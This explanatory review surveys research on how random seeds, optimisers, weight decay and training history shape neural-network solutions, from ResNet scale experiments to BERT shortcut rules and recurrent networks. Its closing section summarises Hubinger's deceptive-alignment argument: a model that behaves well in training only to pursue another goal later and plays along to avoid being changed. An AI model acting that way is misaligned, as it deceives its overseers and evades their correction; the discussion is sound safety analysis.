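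Das and colleagues deliberately chose a low learning rate to make the effect visible. With batches of 128, a standard recipe for training ResNets (a learning rate of 0.1, momentum, weight decay and random changes to the images) gave 94.2% test accuracy at both the smallest and largest scales. With batches of 16, some seeds nearly diverged in the first epoch and never fully recovered, which they attribute to unstable training and not to memory of the starting weights.

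The standard recipe therefore removes the effect of scale on average accuracy, but averaging over ten seeds hides any differences between individual runs.

### Three clocks of forgetting

Epochs are a poor measure of how much a run has forgotten, because 5,000 epochs of one recipe can erase less than 200 of another. Das and colleagues propose three running totals, which they call clocks:

- the SGD clock, (1/b) × Σ η²
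- the weight-decay clock, λ × Σ η
- the adaptive clock, Σ η.

Here η is the learning rate at each step, b is the batch size, λ is the weight decay strength, and the sums run over all training steps. Each clock measures the total strength of a different process that can erase the influence of the starting weights.

The formulas come from linear networks, and a model that multiplies two weights, a and b, is enough to show how they arise. (From here on, b is a weight except in the clock formulas.) With the loss (ab − 1)², any pair whose product is 1 is a perfect solution. As in the linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, gradient descent with infinitely small steps keeps the imbalance D = a² − b² constant. A run from (a, b) = (1, 6) has an imbalance of −35 and ends at about (0.17, 5.92), although (1, 1) would solve the task with much smaller weights overall. At any solution, a² + b²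 = √(D² + 4), so the final size of the weights depends on their starting imbalance.

Weight decay multiplies both a² and b² by e^(−2λt). The gradient also changes them, but its effects cancel in D, so D shrinks at the same rate. Since t is the sum of the learning rates, the weight-decay clock gives how much D has shrunk.

Plain gradient descent also reduces the imbalance slightly, because real steps aren't infinitely small. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to the product ab, one step with learning rate η multiplies the imbalance D by 1 − η²g². With η = 0.01 and g = 2, each step removes 0.04% of the imbalance, and halving it at that rate would take about 1,700 steps. If every step uses the whole dataset, g goes to zero once the model fits, and the imbalance stops shrinking. With small batches, g keeps fluctuating because different examples pull the product in different directions.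 The average squared size of these fluctuations is inversely proportional to the batch size, which gives the SGD clock.

Adam changes the imbalance D much faster than SGD does. At (1, 6) the slope g is 10, so the gradient is 60 for a and 10 for b. A small SGD step lowers a by 60η and b by 10η, which lowers a² and b² by about 120η each, so D barely changes. Adam's first step lowers both weights by about η, so a² falls by about 2η and b² by about 12η, and D moves from −35 towards zero by about 10η. Adam's change in D is proportional to η, while SGD's is proportional to η², so Adam's is far larger when the learning rate is small.

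Adam still needs noise to bring the imbalance D close to zero in this model. When Das and colleagues simulated it without noise, D went from −35 to about −27 and then stopped because the gradients had vanished. When the target varied from step to step, both Adam and SGD brought D to about zero, but this took tens of thousands of steps or more. The calculations for larger linear networks give the size of the change per step but not its direction, so they don't prove that Adam or SGD always reduces the imbalance.

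### Do the clocks predict forgetting?

The weight-decay clock predicts the image-classifier results fairly well. Das and colleagues trained the networks with SGD, using various learning rates and weight-decay strengths. The clock values here don't account for the fall in the learning rate during training, which would roughly halve them all.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Weight decay λ | Weight-decay clock | Spread in test accuracy (points) |
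|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.09 | 23.8 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 18.5 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.94 | 17.4 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 3.75 | 6.6 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 4.7 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 0.001 | 0.01 | 7.5 | 2.8 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 9.4 | 0.3 |

The two recipes with a clock value of 0.94 have nearly the same spread, even though their learning rates differ by a factor of ten. The order isn't perfect further down, and most of these results come from one seed per scale.

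The SGD clock explains why longer training made so little difference. In the main SGD experiment, with batches of 128, the clock reached only 0.0007 after 300 epochs and would reach 0.012 after 5,000. Raising the learning rate to 0.01 and reducing the batch size to 16 brought it to 4.7, and the spread fell to 9.7 points. But the clock is a rough guide at best, because a learning rate of 0.1 with the same batch size brought it to about 470 and still left a spread of 4.5 points.

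For Adam, the adaptive clock is about 750 with batches of 16, 94 with batches of 128 and 47 with batches of 256. The corresponding spreads were 1.6, 4.3 and 5.3 points, so the spread was smaller when the clock was higher, as predicted. AdamW's weight decay was so weak in these experiments that its weight-decay clock stayed below 0.1 at every batch size, which is consistent with the finding that AdamW forgot no more than Adam.

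Das and colleagues also tracked how steeply validation accuracy changed with σ during training. This slope stayed almost constant for plain SGD but fell by a factor of 10 to 100 for the adaptive optimisers. When they plotted the slope against the clocks instead of epochs, the curves for different batch sizes roughly lined up. They describe the clocks as a way to organise the results, since nobody has proved that the formulas hold for nonlinear networks with normalisation layers.

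### When scale acts as a learning rate

Batch normalisation, which ResNets use, gives another explanation for why large starting weights are so harmful. It rescales each unit's activity to a standard average and spread, so doubling a unit's incoming weights leaves its output unchanged but halves their gradient. At the same learning rate, each step is then half as large while the weights are twice as large, so the relative change is a quarter of what it was.

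The largest scale in the experiment was 25 times the smallest, which makes the relative steps in normalised layers about 625 times smaller at the start of training. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 gives only about 17 times as many steps, far too few to make up for this. Some of what the experiment measures as memory could therefore be the effect of a very low effective learning rate. That would still be a dependence on initialisation, but a different kind from that in the two-weight sum, where the starting weights determine which solution training reaches.

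Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, studied how this effective rate changes during training. They found that it depends on the learning rate multiplied by the strength of weight decay, ηλ, which they call the intrinsic learning rate. A simplified calculation shows why. In a normalised layer the gradient is at right angles to the weights, so each step lengthens them slightly, while weight decay shortens them. If r is their length and c is the squared size the gradient would have at length 1, the change in one step is approximately

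change in r⁴ = −4ηλr⁴ + 2η²c

The two terms balance when r⁴ = ηc/(2λ). This value of r doesn't depend on the starting length, and training approaches it over a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). Without weight decay, the weights keep growing from their starting length. If they start very large, the growth may be too slow to matter.

Li, Lyu and Arora conjecture that the function the network computes also settles in a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηλ). With a learning rate η of 0.1 and weight decay λ of 0.0005, 1/(ηλ) is 20,000 steps. Their experiments support the conjecture, but their mathematical analysis doesn't rule out a far longer, exponential time.

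Settling here means that the probabilities of different outcomes stop changing. Individual outcomes can still differ, just as two rolls of a die can differ even though the average of many rolls is close to 3.5 however the thrower holds the die. The starting scale could therefore have no lasting effect on training, and individual runs could still reach different solutions.

### Forgetting more and splitting more

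Kwok and colleagues' findings seem to contradict the image-classifier results. When they trained slightly perturbed copies of a network, both Adam and weight decay made training less stable, with larger loss barriers between the finished copies. If these methods erase the effect of the starting weights, we might expect them to erase the effect of a tiny perturbation too.

The two studies overlap on four features of the recipe, and the results follow the same pattern for all of them:

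| Change to the recipe | Memory of the starting scale (Das and colleagues) | Barriers after a perturbation (Kwok and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Larger batches | Mostly increases | Decrease |
| Lower learning rate (in Kwok and colleagues' case, a longer warm-up) | Increases | Decrease |
| No weight decay | Increases | Decrease |
| Adam instead of SGD | Decreases | Increase |

The changes that reduce the influence of a network's starting scale also make copies more likely to diverge. The common cause may be larger or noisier effective steps, which move the weights further from where they began and can also enlarge a small difference between two runs. In a network with normalisation, weight decay keeps the weights small, so a given learning rate has more effect.

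The step-size explanation is a conjecture. Kwok and colleagues suggest a related one, that Adam and weight decay affect the sharpness of the loss (how steeply it curves around a solution), but they didn't test it. One could test the step-size conjecture by adjusting the learning rate so that the relative step is the same with and without weight decay. If the difference in barriers disappeared, step size would be the likely cause.

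### Weight decay and attention heads

Weight decay can also make the attention heads of separately trained language models more alike. Bali and colleagues trained matching sets of models with Adam and with AdamW, which adds weight decay, and compared attention heads across seeds. AdamW clearly raised the similarity scores in models with 8 and 12 layers and in all the attention-only models, but it made little difference in other models with 2 or 4 layers. Performance, measured by perplexity, hardly changed.

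Bali and colleagues think the cause is the size of the weights. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to have less stable heads. AdamW also reduced the size of the heads' outputs. This is reasonable evidence, but the link with query weights is a correlation. Comparing several strengths of weight decay would be a direct test.

Some of the improvement could also come from how the score is calculated. Smaller query weights tend to spread a head's attention more evenly, and evenly spread patterns resemble one another. If one head attends only to the first of ten tokens and another only to the second, their cosine similarity is 0. If each instead spreads half its attention evenly over all ten, the similarity rises to 0.23, although the heads still attend most to different tokens. Comparing mismatched heads within each set of models would show how much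 of the gain comes from this effect.

The residual stream, the running total that the heads add to, showed no major difference between the two optimisers. AdamW seems to affect how the heads attend more than how information is arranged overall.

The product model shows that runs can become more alike in one respect and still have a barrier between them. Suppose one run starts at (1, 6) and another at (−6, −1). With very small steps and no weight decay, they end at about (0.17, 5.92) and (−5.92, −0.17), so the first has nearly all its weight in b and the second in a. With slight weight decay, they end near (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so both divide the weight evenly. But the loss is 1 at (0, 0), halfway between them, so they are still in different basins. Weight decay lowers the barrier here from about 86 to 1, so this example doesn't explain why Kwok and colleagues found larger barriers with weight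 decay.

The second pair of solutions compute the same function, since (−1) × (−1) = 1. They would count as identical under a score that ignores signs, but as separate under a barrier measurement. In real networks, the copies may also compute different functions, as Kwok and colleagues concluded when reordering units failed to lower the barriers.

The studies also made different comparisons. Das and colleagues compared average accuracy across starting scales, Bali and colleagues compared heads in models with different seeds, and Kwok and colleagues compared copies that began almost identical. None of them measured all three outcomes on the same networks, so differences in architecture and task could also explain part of the apparent conflict.

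### What survives when the scale is gone

Weight decay favours solutions with small weights, so it can remove all influence of the starting weights only if one solution is smaller than all the others. The two-weight sum has one such solution, (1, 1). The product model has two equally small solutions, (1, 1) and (−1, −1), so weight decay favours neither. The signs of the starting weights can still determine which one a run reaches, even after their scale has stopped mattering.

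Clock addition has the same property on a larger scale, since solutions with different frequencies can be equally good. Ding and colleagues' networks needed weight decay to generalise, but the starting strengths of the frequencies still largely determined which ones remained after training.

In larger networks, many weights keep the signs they had at the start of training. *Sign Lock-In* (2026) finds that weights seldom move between clearly positive and clearly negative, and that each further flip is rarer than the last by a roughly constant factor. A gradient has to push a weight through zero to flip its sign, because weight decay only multiplies the weight by a number slightly below 1.

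This persistence makes networks harder to compress. Random signs have no pattern to exploit, so storing them takes about one bit per weight, and they remain almost as random after training. Because training usually keeps the signs it starts with, *Sign Lock-In* proposes starting from a regular pattern of signs that a short formula can reproduce, and training in a way that preserves it.

A network that keeps the signs of its starting weights can keep a great deal of detail from them, even when their overall scale no longer affects accuracy. Different signs don't necessarily make two networks compute different things, because some sign patterns are as interchangeable as the order of units.

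There is evidence that language models keep a trace of their random starting weights after training. An untrained transformer already has small biases that depend on those weights. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) compared these biases before and after training on about 10 billion tokens. The trained models' biases matched those of their own untrained versions to a statistically significant degree (p < 0.01), and models from different seeds had distinct bias profiles. The paper reports that this fingerprint can still be verified in models with around 7 billion parameters.

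This contradicts a broad conclusion by Das and colleagues, who wrote that initialisation shouldn't leave "a persistent fingerprint" under modern training with plenty of regularisation. Their experiments support this for the effect of initialisation scale on ResNet accuracy. But they varied only the scale and averaged over seeds, so they couldn't have detected a fingerprint that differs from seed to seed. A small p-value doesn't mean the trace is large, though, or that it affects the model's behaviour.

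*Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (2025) trained classifiers to identify which model had written a text, using models that differed only in their starting weights or only in the order of their training data. It tested the models at six points between 10 billion and 1 trillion training tokens, and reports that in both cases their behaviour converged with enough training on the same data.

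The two fingerprint results can both be correct. A model could keep an internal trace of its seed that has almost no effect on its output, or the trace could fade between 10 billion and 1 trillion tokens of training. Running the seed test on the longer-trained models would distinguish these possibilities.

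## When do equally accurate networks settle on different solutions?

Two runs can give nearly the same answers on an ordinary test set and very different ones on other inputs. Test examples usually come from the same source as the training data, so a shortcut that works on the training data tends to work on the test set too. Researchers therefore check whether runs have learned the same rule by using out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from the training data.

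### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to predict whether the first sentence in each pair implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 runs began with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the order of the training data and the starting weights of a small classifier on top of BERT.

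All 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI pairs. Two runs gave the same label to 93.1% of the pairs on average. Of the 9,815 pairs, every run got the same 6,526 right and the same 526 wrong.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the runs on HANS, a set of sentence pairs on which certain shortcuts fail. One shortcut is to answer "implied" whenever the second sentence uses only words from the first. This gives the wrong answer for "The nurse phoned the pilot" and "The pilot phoned the nurse". The runs' accuracy on pairs with the subject and object swapped in this way ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

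That range makes the runs look more evenly spread than they were. The average was 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, and guessing would have scored 50%. Most runs therefore followed the shortcut most of the time, and even the best run was far from reliable. The runs also had fairly similar scores in five of the six main categories of HANS. On some types of sentence, they all failed. For example, no run scored above 4% on passives, where the mistake is to infer "The pilot phoned the nurse" from "The pilot was phoned by the nurse".

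Earlier studies had found similar differences on artificial tasks. In one that McCoy and colleagues describe, 50 networks consistently scored above 99% on the ordinary test, but their scores on one set of unfamiliar inputs ranged from almost 0% to over 90%. The BERT result is more worrying because nobody designed MNLI to leave the right rule ambiguous.

Such a difference can be hard to detect from an ordinary test score. If a shortcut fails on one test pair in 200, a model that always uses it loses half a percentage point of accuracy, which is less than the 1.2-point gap between the best and worst of the 100 runs.

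Fine-tuned runs sometimes differ in accuracy even on the ordinary test. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. After accounting for variation due to the choice of test examples, the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. Some runs of the larger model were better than others, which is a different problem from equally accurate runs using different rules.

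### Two groups of solutions

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared the weights of the same 100 models by measuring the loss barriers between them on ordinary MNLI pairs. There was little or no barrier among the models that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS, or among those that did worst, but there were large barriers between the two groups. The researchers also tried to match units between runs with one of the *Git Re-Basin* methods, but the units were already in matching order, so reordering probably can't explain the barriers.

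They then grouped the models using only the barriers, and a model's group predicted its HANS accuracy well. Models in the larger group seemed to use sentence structure, though still through shortcuts, while those in the smaller group treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words. Models fine-tuned to spot duplicate questions also fell into groups that predicted how they handled rearranged words. On a third task, judging whether sentences are grammatical, very few runs fell outside the main group.

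*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) slightly overstates the match when it describes sorting the MNLI models by HANS score and sorting them by barriers as essentially equivalent. Juneja and colleagues note that models near the boundary between the groups behave somewhat like the other group. The groups also differed slightly in ordinary MNLI accuracy, so their solutions were not exactly equally good.

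Longer training didn't reliably bring the groups together. On the duplicate-question task, some runs near the boundary moved into the larger group, but runs near the centre of either group moved further into their own group.

### Two rules for asking a question

With BERT, researchers have to infer a model's rule from its mistakes. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024) uses a simpler task with two known rules. The model has to turn a statement into a question, such as "The dog will chase the cat that can swim" into "Will the dog chase the cat that can swim?" It could produce this question either by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the linear rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary (the hierarchical rule, which is correct in English).

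The hierarchical and linear rules turn "The dog that can swim will bark" into different questions. The hierarchical rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", while the linear rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" Qin and colleagues left all questions of this kind out of training and used them as the out-of-distribution test. A model that always uses the hierarchical rule scores 100% on this test, and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

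The training data also included statements for the model to copy unchanged. Some had a clause in the middle, like the one about the dog that can swim, and others had one at the end. Copying doesn't require either question rule, so these examples never directly contradict the linear one. But a clause in the middle separates a subject from its verb, which makes the next word harder to predict without tracking the sentence's structure.

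Qin and colleagues trained small transformers with 50 seeds for each mix of data. Every run scored 100% on ordinary questions, but the copied statements strongly affected the other test:

- With no middle clauses in the copied statements, none of the 50 runs learned the hierarchical rule.
- With middle clauses in all of them, the runs strongly favoured the hierarchical rule.
- With a mix, such as 90% middle clauses and 10% end clauses, some runs settled on each rule and others settled on neither.

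The runs that settled on neither rule kept changing their answers during training. Qin and colleagues measured this by averaging the size of the change in out-of-distribution accuracy from one checkpoint to the next. A run that stays at 100% scores 0, and one that alternates between 40% and 80% scores 40 points. All the runs with stable accuracy ended at either 0% or 100%, although a run that stayed at 50% would also have counted as stable.

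The number of different sentence structures in the copied statements also affected the results. With fewer than five, the runs were stable but applied the hierarchical rule only to structures they had already seen. With 5 to 20, many runs were unstable. With 50 or more, the runs reliably learned the general rule. A moderate amount of variety can therefore make runs less consistent than very little or a lot.

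### Why the average is misleading

When some runs learn one rule and others learn another, their scores can form two separate peaks. On an ordinary test set, by contrast, Jordan found that a run's errors on different images were almost independent. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions and runs average 60%. The standard deviation between runs is about 1.5 percentage points if each answer is independent, but 49 points if a single rule decides every answer, so that 60% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%.

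Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, argue that two-peaked scores can explain some of the sudden jumps in ability as language models get larger. Suppose, for example, that researchers train models from ten seeds at each of five sizes, and that a run scores 90% if it learns the necessary rule and 0% if it doesn't.

| Model size | Successful runs out of ten | Average score | Most common score |
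|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 4 | 36% | 0% |
| 4 | 6 | 54% | 90% |
| 5 | 9 | 81% | 90% |

The chance that a run succeeds rises gradually with model size, but neither curve shows this. The average score rises steadily, as though each model were a little better than the last, even though no run scores near the averages of 36% or 54%. The most common score jumps from 0% to 90% between the third and fourth sizes, although only two more runs succeed.

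A researcher who trains only one model of each size could see a jump at almost any point. The ability could even seem to disappear, since there is a 16% chance of picking a successful run at the third size and a failed one at the fourth. Using three seeds helps, but the average can still vary widely. At the third size, the average of three of the ten runs could be 0%, 30%, 60% or 90%, and the chance that all three fail is one in six.

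Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers from 200 random seeds at each model size. The transformers learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits, and the researchers then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that could add the longer numbers and a group that mostly couldn't. The most common score rose suddenly with size, while the share of successful runs and their average score mostly rose gradually.

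The second peak appeared abruptly once the models had at least three layers or two attention heads per layer. No one-layer model, however wide, succeeded on the longer numbers. Models therefore needed a minimum size to learn the rule, but that minimum was well below the size at which most runs learned it.

Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss, which can change gradually, on the hardest digit of each answer, and the runs still fell into groups. So the peaks aren't just a result of marking each answer right or wrong.

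They couldn't afford to train large language models many times from scratch. As a substitute, they took Qwen2.5 models, replaced the weights of the last attention layer and the output layer with random ones, and continued training with 80 different seeds. The data were news articles mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test on many subjects. For the model with half a billion parameters, the results depended on the share of MMLU questions:

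- At 5%, most runs scored close to 0% on MMLU.
- At 10%, one group stayed near 0%, while the other scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing.
- Above 20%, all 80 runs scored around 25% or higher.

Runs that scored near 0% hadn't learned to answer in the right format, so the gap between the groups mostly reflects differences in format rather than knowledge. The runs also shared most of their pretrained weights, so this isn't a direct test of how much separately pretrained models differ. But it does show that the split can occur in a real language model. The language-modelling loss on the training data didn't reveal the split, because its distribution across runs had a single peak.

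### When two rules always give the same answer

In the grammar experiments, the copied statements favoured one rule or the other. In the August preprint *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) removed even that evidence. They trained 26-million-parameter transformers on artificial documents in which a fact changes. For example, a document might state three times that Ann's hat is red, then once that it is blue, and finally ask for the colour of her hat. In every training document, the right answer was both the most recent value and the rarest, so a model could get the same loss by learning to pick the most recent value or by learning to pick the rarest.

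To tell the rules apart, Liao and Liang edited test documents to swap how often the two values appeared. In the example, they keep the first "red" and change the other two to "blue". Blue is still the most recent value, but red is now the rarest. They recorded the share of 400 documents in which the edit made the model favour the old value (red) more. A share near 1 means that repeating a value makes the model less likely to choose it, and a share near 0 means the opposite.

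They used five levels of repetition and five ranges of distance between the last change and the question, with three seeds for each of the 25 combinations. All 75 runs answered at least 99.9% of ordinary test documents correctly. But in 13 of the 25 combinations, the share differed between seeds by more than 0.3. In the most extreme case, the shares were 0.10, 0.48 and 0.98. The uncertainty from testing 400 documents was about 0.025, which is too small to explain these differences.

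Further training didn't remove the widest gaps. Liao and Liang compared the gaps from steps 8,000 to 12,000 with those from steps 12,000 to 16,000, when training ended. Of the three widest gaps, one stayed at 0.88, one fell from 0.95 to 0.90, and one rose from 0.49 to 0.54. Across the 20 combinations with enough checkpoints, the average gap fell from 0.335 to 0.305, which could be chance.

These gaps may not be permanent. Liao and Liang retrained some runs with the same seed but twice as many steps and a learning rate that fell more slowly. The share rose from 0.35 to 0.91 in one case, from 0.45 to 0.98 in another, and from 0.47 to 0.79 in a third. In a fourth, it barely changed, going from 0.58 to 0.54. All the large changes were increases, so more of the runs might agree after much longer training.

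A single run can also switch from one solution to another without any change in accuracy. By step 5,000, one run had learned to look up the right fact. Until at least step 10,000, repeating a value made the network favour it in most documents. By step 12,000, repetition had the opposite effect in 86% of documents. Accuracy was 100% throughout, and the change was not visible in the training loss.

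The runs did learn to look facts up at roughly the same time. Before that, they relied on a cruder shortcut, such as copying the value a fixed distance from the end. With three repetitions of the old value, the average step at which this change happened ranged from 4,220 to 6,100 across seeds. With five it ranged from 1,740 to 2,660, and with eight from 740 to 1,180. Trott's Pythia seeds likewise developed the same kind of attention head at about the same time, but often in different layers.

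### What makes recurrent networks agree

Recurrent neural networks offer a way to test which features of a task make runs agree. They process a sequence one step at a time and carry information forward in their hidden activity. In the basic version,

hₜ = tanh(W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ + b)

where hₜ is the hidden activity at step t, xₜ is the input, and W_h, W_x and b are the learned weights. Neuroscientists often train these networks on the same tasks as animals, then study how the networks solve them for clues about the brain. This works best if networks trained on the same task find the same solution.

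Whether two equally accurate networks have settled on different solutions depends partly on what counts as different. For example, a network could remember whether the last signal was positive or negative by switching between two stable patterns of activity. Another network could have the same two states and switch between them in the same way, but use quite different patterns for them. In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019), Maheswaranathan and colleagues compared architectures and found that the networks' dynamics, meaning how activity moves between states, were often alike even when the geometry of the activity patterns differed.

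Later studies found more variety. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) sorted the solutions to each of several tasks into a few types, partly by testing how the networks extrapolated beyond their training. In a two-neuron network, it traced the type of solution to the starting connections. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) reports that one feature of its networks was largely the same in every run, but that the networks as a whole used several structures for the same task.

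Huang and Rajan (2026), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, a summary of research at Harvard's Kempner Institute, measured how much solutions vary in 3,400 networks. "Solution degeneracy" is their term for this variation. The four tasks were storing several on-off values, comparing two signals separated by a delay, generating waves, and keeping track of a position from a series of movements. They trained every network to a similar, low error, and compared networks with different seeds in three ways:

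- For behaviour, they tested the networks on sequences twice as long as those in training and measured how much the results varied.
- For dynamics, they used a method called dynamical similarity analysis, which compares how hidden activity changes over time and largely ignores the shape of the patterns.
- For weights, they measured the distance between the networks' recurrent weights (W_h) after allowing for the order of the units.

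Testing networks on longer sequences than they were trained on can reveal differences that training didn't penalise. If the training delays are short, a memory that slowly fades may work as well as one that lasts indefinitely. Doubling the delay could make the network whose memory fades fail.

Huang and Rajan then varied the task and the networks, with these effects on how alike the runs were:

| Change | Behaviour on longer sequences | Dynamics | Weights |
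|---|---|---|---|
| More complex task | More alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Stronger feature learning | Less alike | More alike | Less alike |
| Wider network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Sparsity or low-rank penalty | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Huang and Rajan made tasks more complex by adding input and output channels, lengthening the delay, or requiring the network to track something else. Each change rules out some solutions that would have worked before, which may be why the networks' dynamics became more alike. Their weights, however, became more different, and Huang and Rajan suggest this is because good solutions to harder tasks lie further apart. The weights also had to move further from their starting values to solve these tasks. If the weights grew as well, some of the extra distance could reflect their size.

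In feature learning, a network substantially changes its hidden activity to suit the task. In the alternative, "lazy" learning, it mostly reuses the random features it started with. Huang and Rajan controlled the balance by dividing the network's output by a constant, with larger constants forcing bigger changes inside the network. More feature learning made the dynamics more alike across runs, but behaviour on longer sequences became less alike. Huang and Rajan suggest that the networks had become too specialised to the training sequences. In one sentence of their summary, they write that behaviour became more alike, but the section heading, the figure and the rest of the discussion contradict this.

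The last row covers penalties that push many weights to zero or limit activity to a few main patterns. Huang and Rajan think these penalties remove features the task doesn't need, which leaves fewer ways for runs to differ.

The finding about width seems to conflict with the results for transformers. When Zhao and colleagues trained models on the question task with 90% middle clauses, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% out of distribution. Most six-layer runs scored 100%, but some scored 0%, so the larger models disagreed more. The smaller ones apparently couldn't learn either rule properly.

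Agreement may therefore fall before it rises as networks get larger. In the ten-seed example, 0, 16, 24, 24 and 9 of the 45 possible pairs of runs have different outcomes, from the smallest network size to the largest. The smallest networks agree because they all fail, while agreement is high again at the largest size because most runs succeed. Huang and Rajan compared only networks that had already learned their task, which would leave out the stage where all runs fail. Because widening a network usually weakens feature learning, they also held its strength constant. Making a network bigger without that control might not have the same effect.

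### Equal loss doesn't always mean different solutions

Runs tend to agree when the training data penalise every alternative. They can differ when several rules fit equally well, but they don't always. In Qin and colleagues' experiment without middle clauses, both question rules fitted every training question, yet all 50 runs failed to learn the hierarchical one. Training favoured a simpler solution even though the data didn't require it.

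Liao and Liang's results also show a preference of this kind. The two rules had equal loss in every document, but the average share of documents in which repetition made a value less attractive rose from 0.48 with three repetitions to 0.96 with twelve, then fell to 0.88 with sixteen. In two of the combinations with twelve repetitions, all three seeds had shares above 0.99. One rule may be easier to learn than another with the same loss, and weight decay can favour the rule that needs smaller weights. The runs seem to differ most when these preferences are weak.

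Agreement between seeds is poor evidence that a task has only one solution. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trained networks one after another and penalised each new network if a linear map could predict its activity from that of the earlier ones. The new networks solved the same standard tasks in ways that ordinary training rarely finds. They tended to hold information in continuously changing patterns of activity, whereas ordinary networks hold it in stable or slowly changing ones. Some did better than ordinary networks on difficult out-of-distribution tests.

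The obvious way to make runs agree is to add data that contradict the unwanted rule, and McCoy and colleagues recommend training sets that cover more kinds of sentence. It isn't clear how much of this data a model would need. Fine-tuning produced both groups of BERT models even though they differed in ordinary accuracy, and so probably differed slightly in loss. Liao and Liang point out that they didn't run a comparison with training documents that distinguish recency from rarity. Adding such documents in increasing amounts, with many seeds for each amount, would show how strong the evidence has to be before the runs agree.

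## How much does the training history shape the finished network?

Training runs from different seeds can all reach the same solution and still be easy to redirect. The one-weight model with the loss (w² − 1)² has solutions at 1 and −1. If the starting weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1, only about one run in 3.5 million starts below zero, so practically every run ends at 1. But using the loss (w + 1)² for the first five steps, with a learning rate of 0.1, moves a run from 0.5 to about −0.51. When the original loss is restored, that run continues to −1, as does practically every other run.

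Networks trained from different seeds would agree almost perfectly under either recipe, so comparing them would not reveal that five early steps can change the outcome. Seed robustness means that different random starts lead to the same result. Intervention robustness means that the result also stays the same when the training is deliberately changed. A network can have seed robustness without intervention robustness.

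Readers of *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, the 2022 essay by Hebbar and Hubinger, disagreed about which of these properties matters. One commenter was willing to bet that most current architectures show basically no path dependence, because training replicates so reliably. Another replied with an example of a small network trained on toy data. About 100 steps with an L1 penalty, a penalty on the total size of the weights, changed the network's boundary between classes. The change lasted for at least 5,000 further steps with no penalty or weight decay to erase it. The same commenter argued that even if all but one in 10¹⁵ random starts led to the same outcome, a simple nudge could still steer training to the exception. The first commenter agreed this was probably possible but wouldn't call it path dependence.

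A researcher who finds a circuit in one run can expect it in a retrained copy only if the circuit is robust to a change of seed. A developer who hopes to shape a model by intervening early in training needs the final model to be sensitive to that intervention.

### Two extremes

Hebbar and Hubinger describe two extremes and stay mostly agnostic about which is closer to reality.

| Question | High path dependence | Low path dependence |
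|---|---|---|
| Do runs end up alike? | No, and small changes to the recipe matter | Yes, even under similar but not identical recipes |
| Does it matter which circuits form first? | Yes | No |
| Do early circuits survive? | Yes, the finished model still uses them | Often not, because better ones replace them |
| Do a model's general properties change late in training? | Rarely | Often, and drastically |
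| What predicts the finished model? | A step-by-step account of training | A fixed measure of the solution, such as its simplicity |

An early circuit could have a lasting influence if it handles part of the task and so removes the gradient that a rival circuit would need to form. But this influence would be small if a much better solution developed later in training and replaced the old circuits, as happens to memorisation in grokking.

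Hebbar and Hubinger suspect, without proof, that a training process at one extreme in one row of this table will be at the same extreme in the others. Clock addition seems to mix the two. Its networks discard their memorised solution late in training, as expected at the low extreme, but their final frequencies still depend on their starting values, as expected at the high extreme. In Liao and Liang's experiments, networks trained from different seeds settled on different rules, and one run also switched rules late in training. For a run like that, inspecting the network halfway through or training a second seed would not reveal what the finished model does.

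In the comments, one reader suggested treating path dependence as a property of each training process that developers could try to increase or reduce. The reader also pointed out that path dependence is easier to show than to rule out. Two runs that behave differently are enough to show it, but ruling it out would require showing that runs agree on practically every input.

### What this means for deceptive alignment

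*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) applies the two extremes to the worry that an advanced AI could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, which it could pursue later. During training, such a model acts just like one that has the intended goal, so the training data can't separate the two. Which one a developer gets depends on the inductive bias of training, which is its tendency to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well.

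Hubinger assumes that training is hard and varied enough that any successful model must understand exactly what its developers want. He then compares three kinds of model that would all perform perfectly:

- An internally aligned model has the intended goal built in.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a pointer to the goal. It aims at whatever its knowledge of the world tells it the developers want.
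- A deceptively aligned model has some unrelated long-term goal and plays along to avoid being changed.

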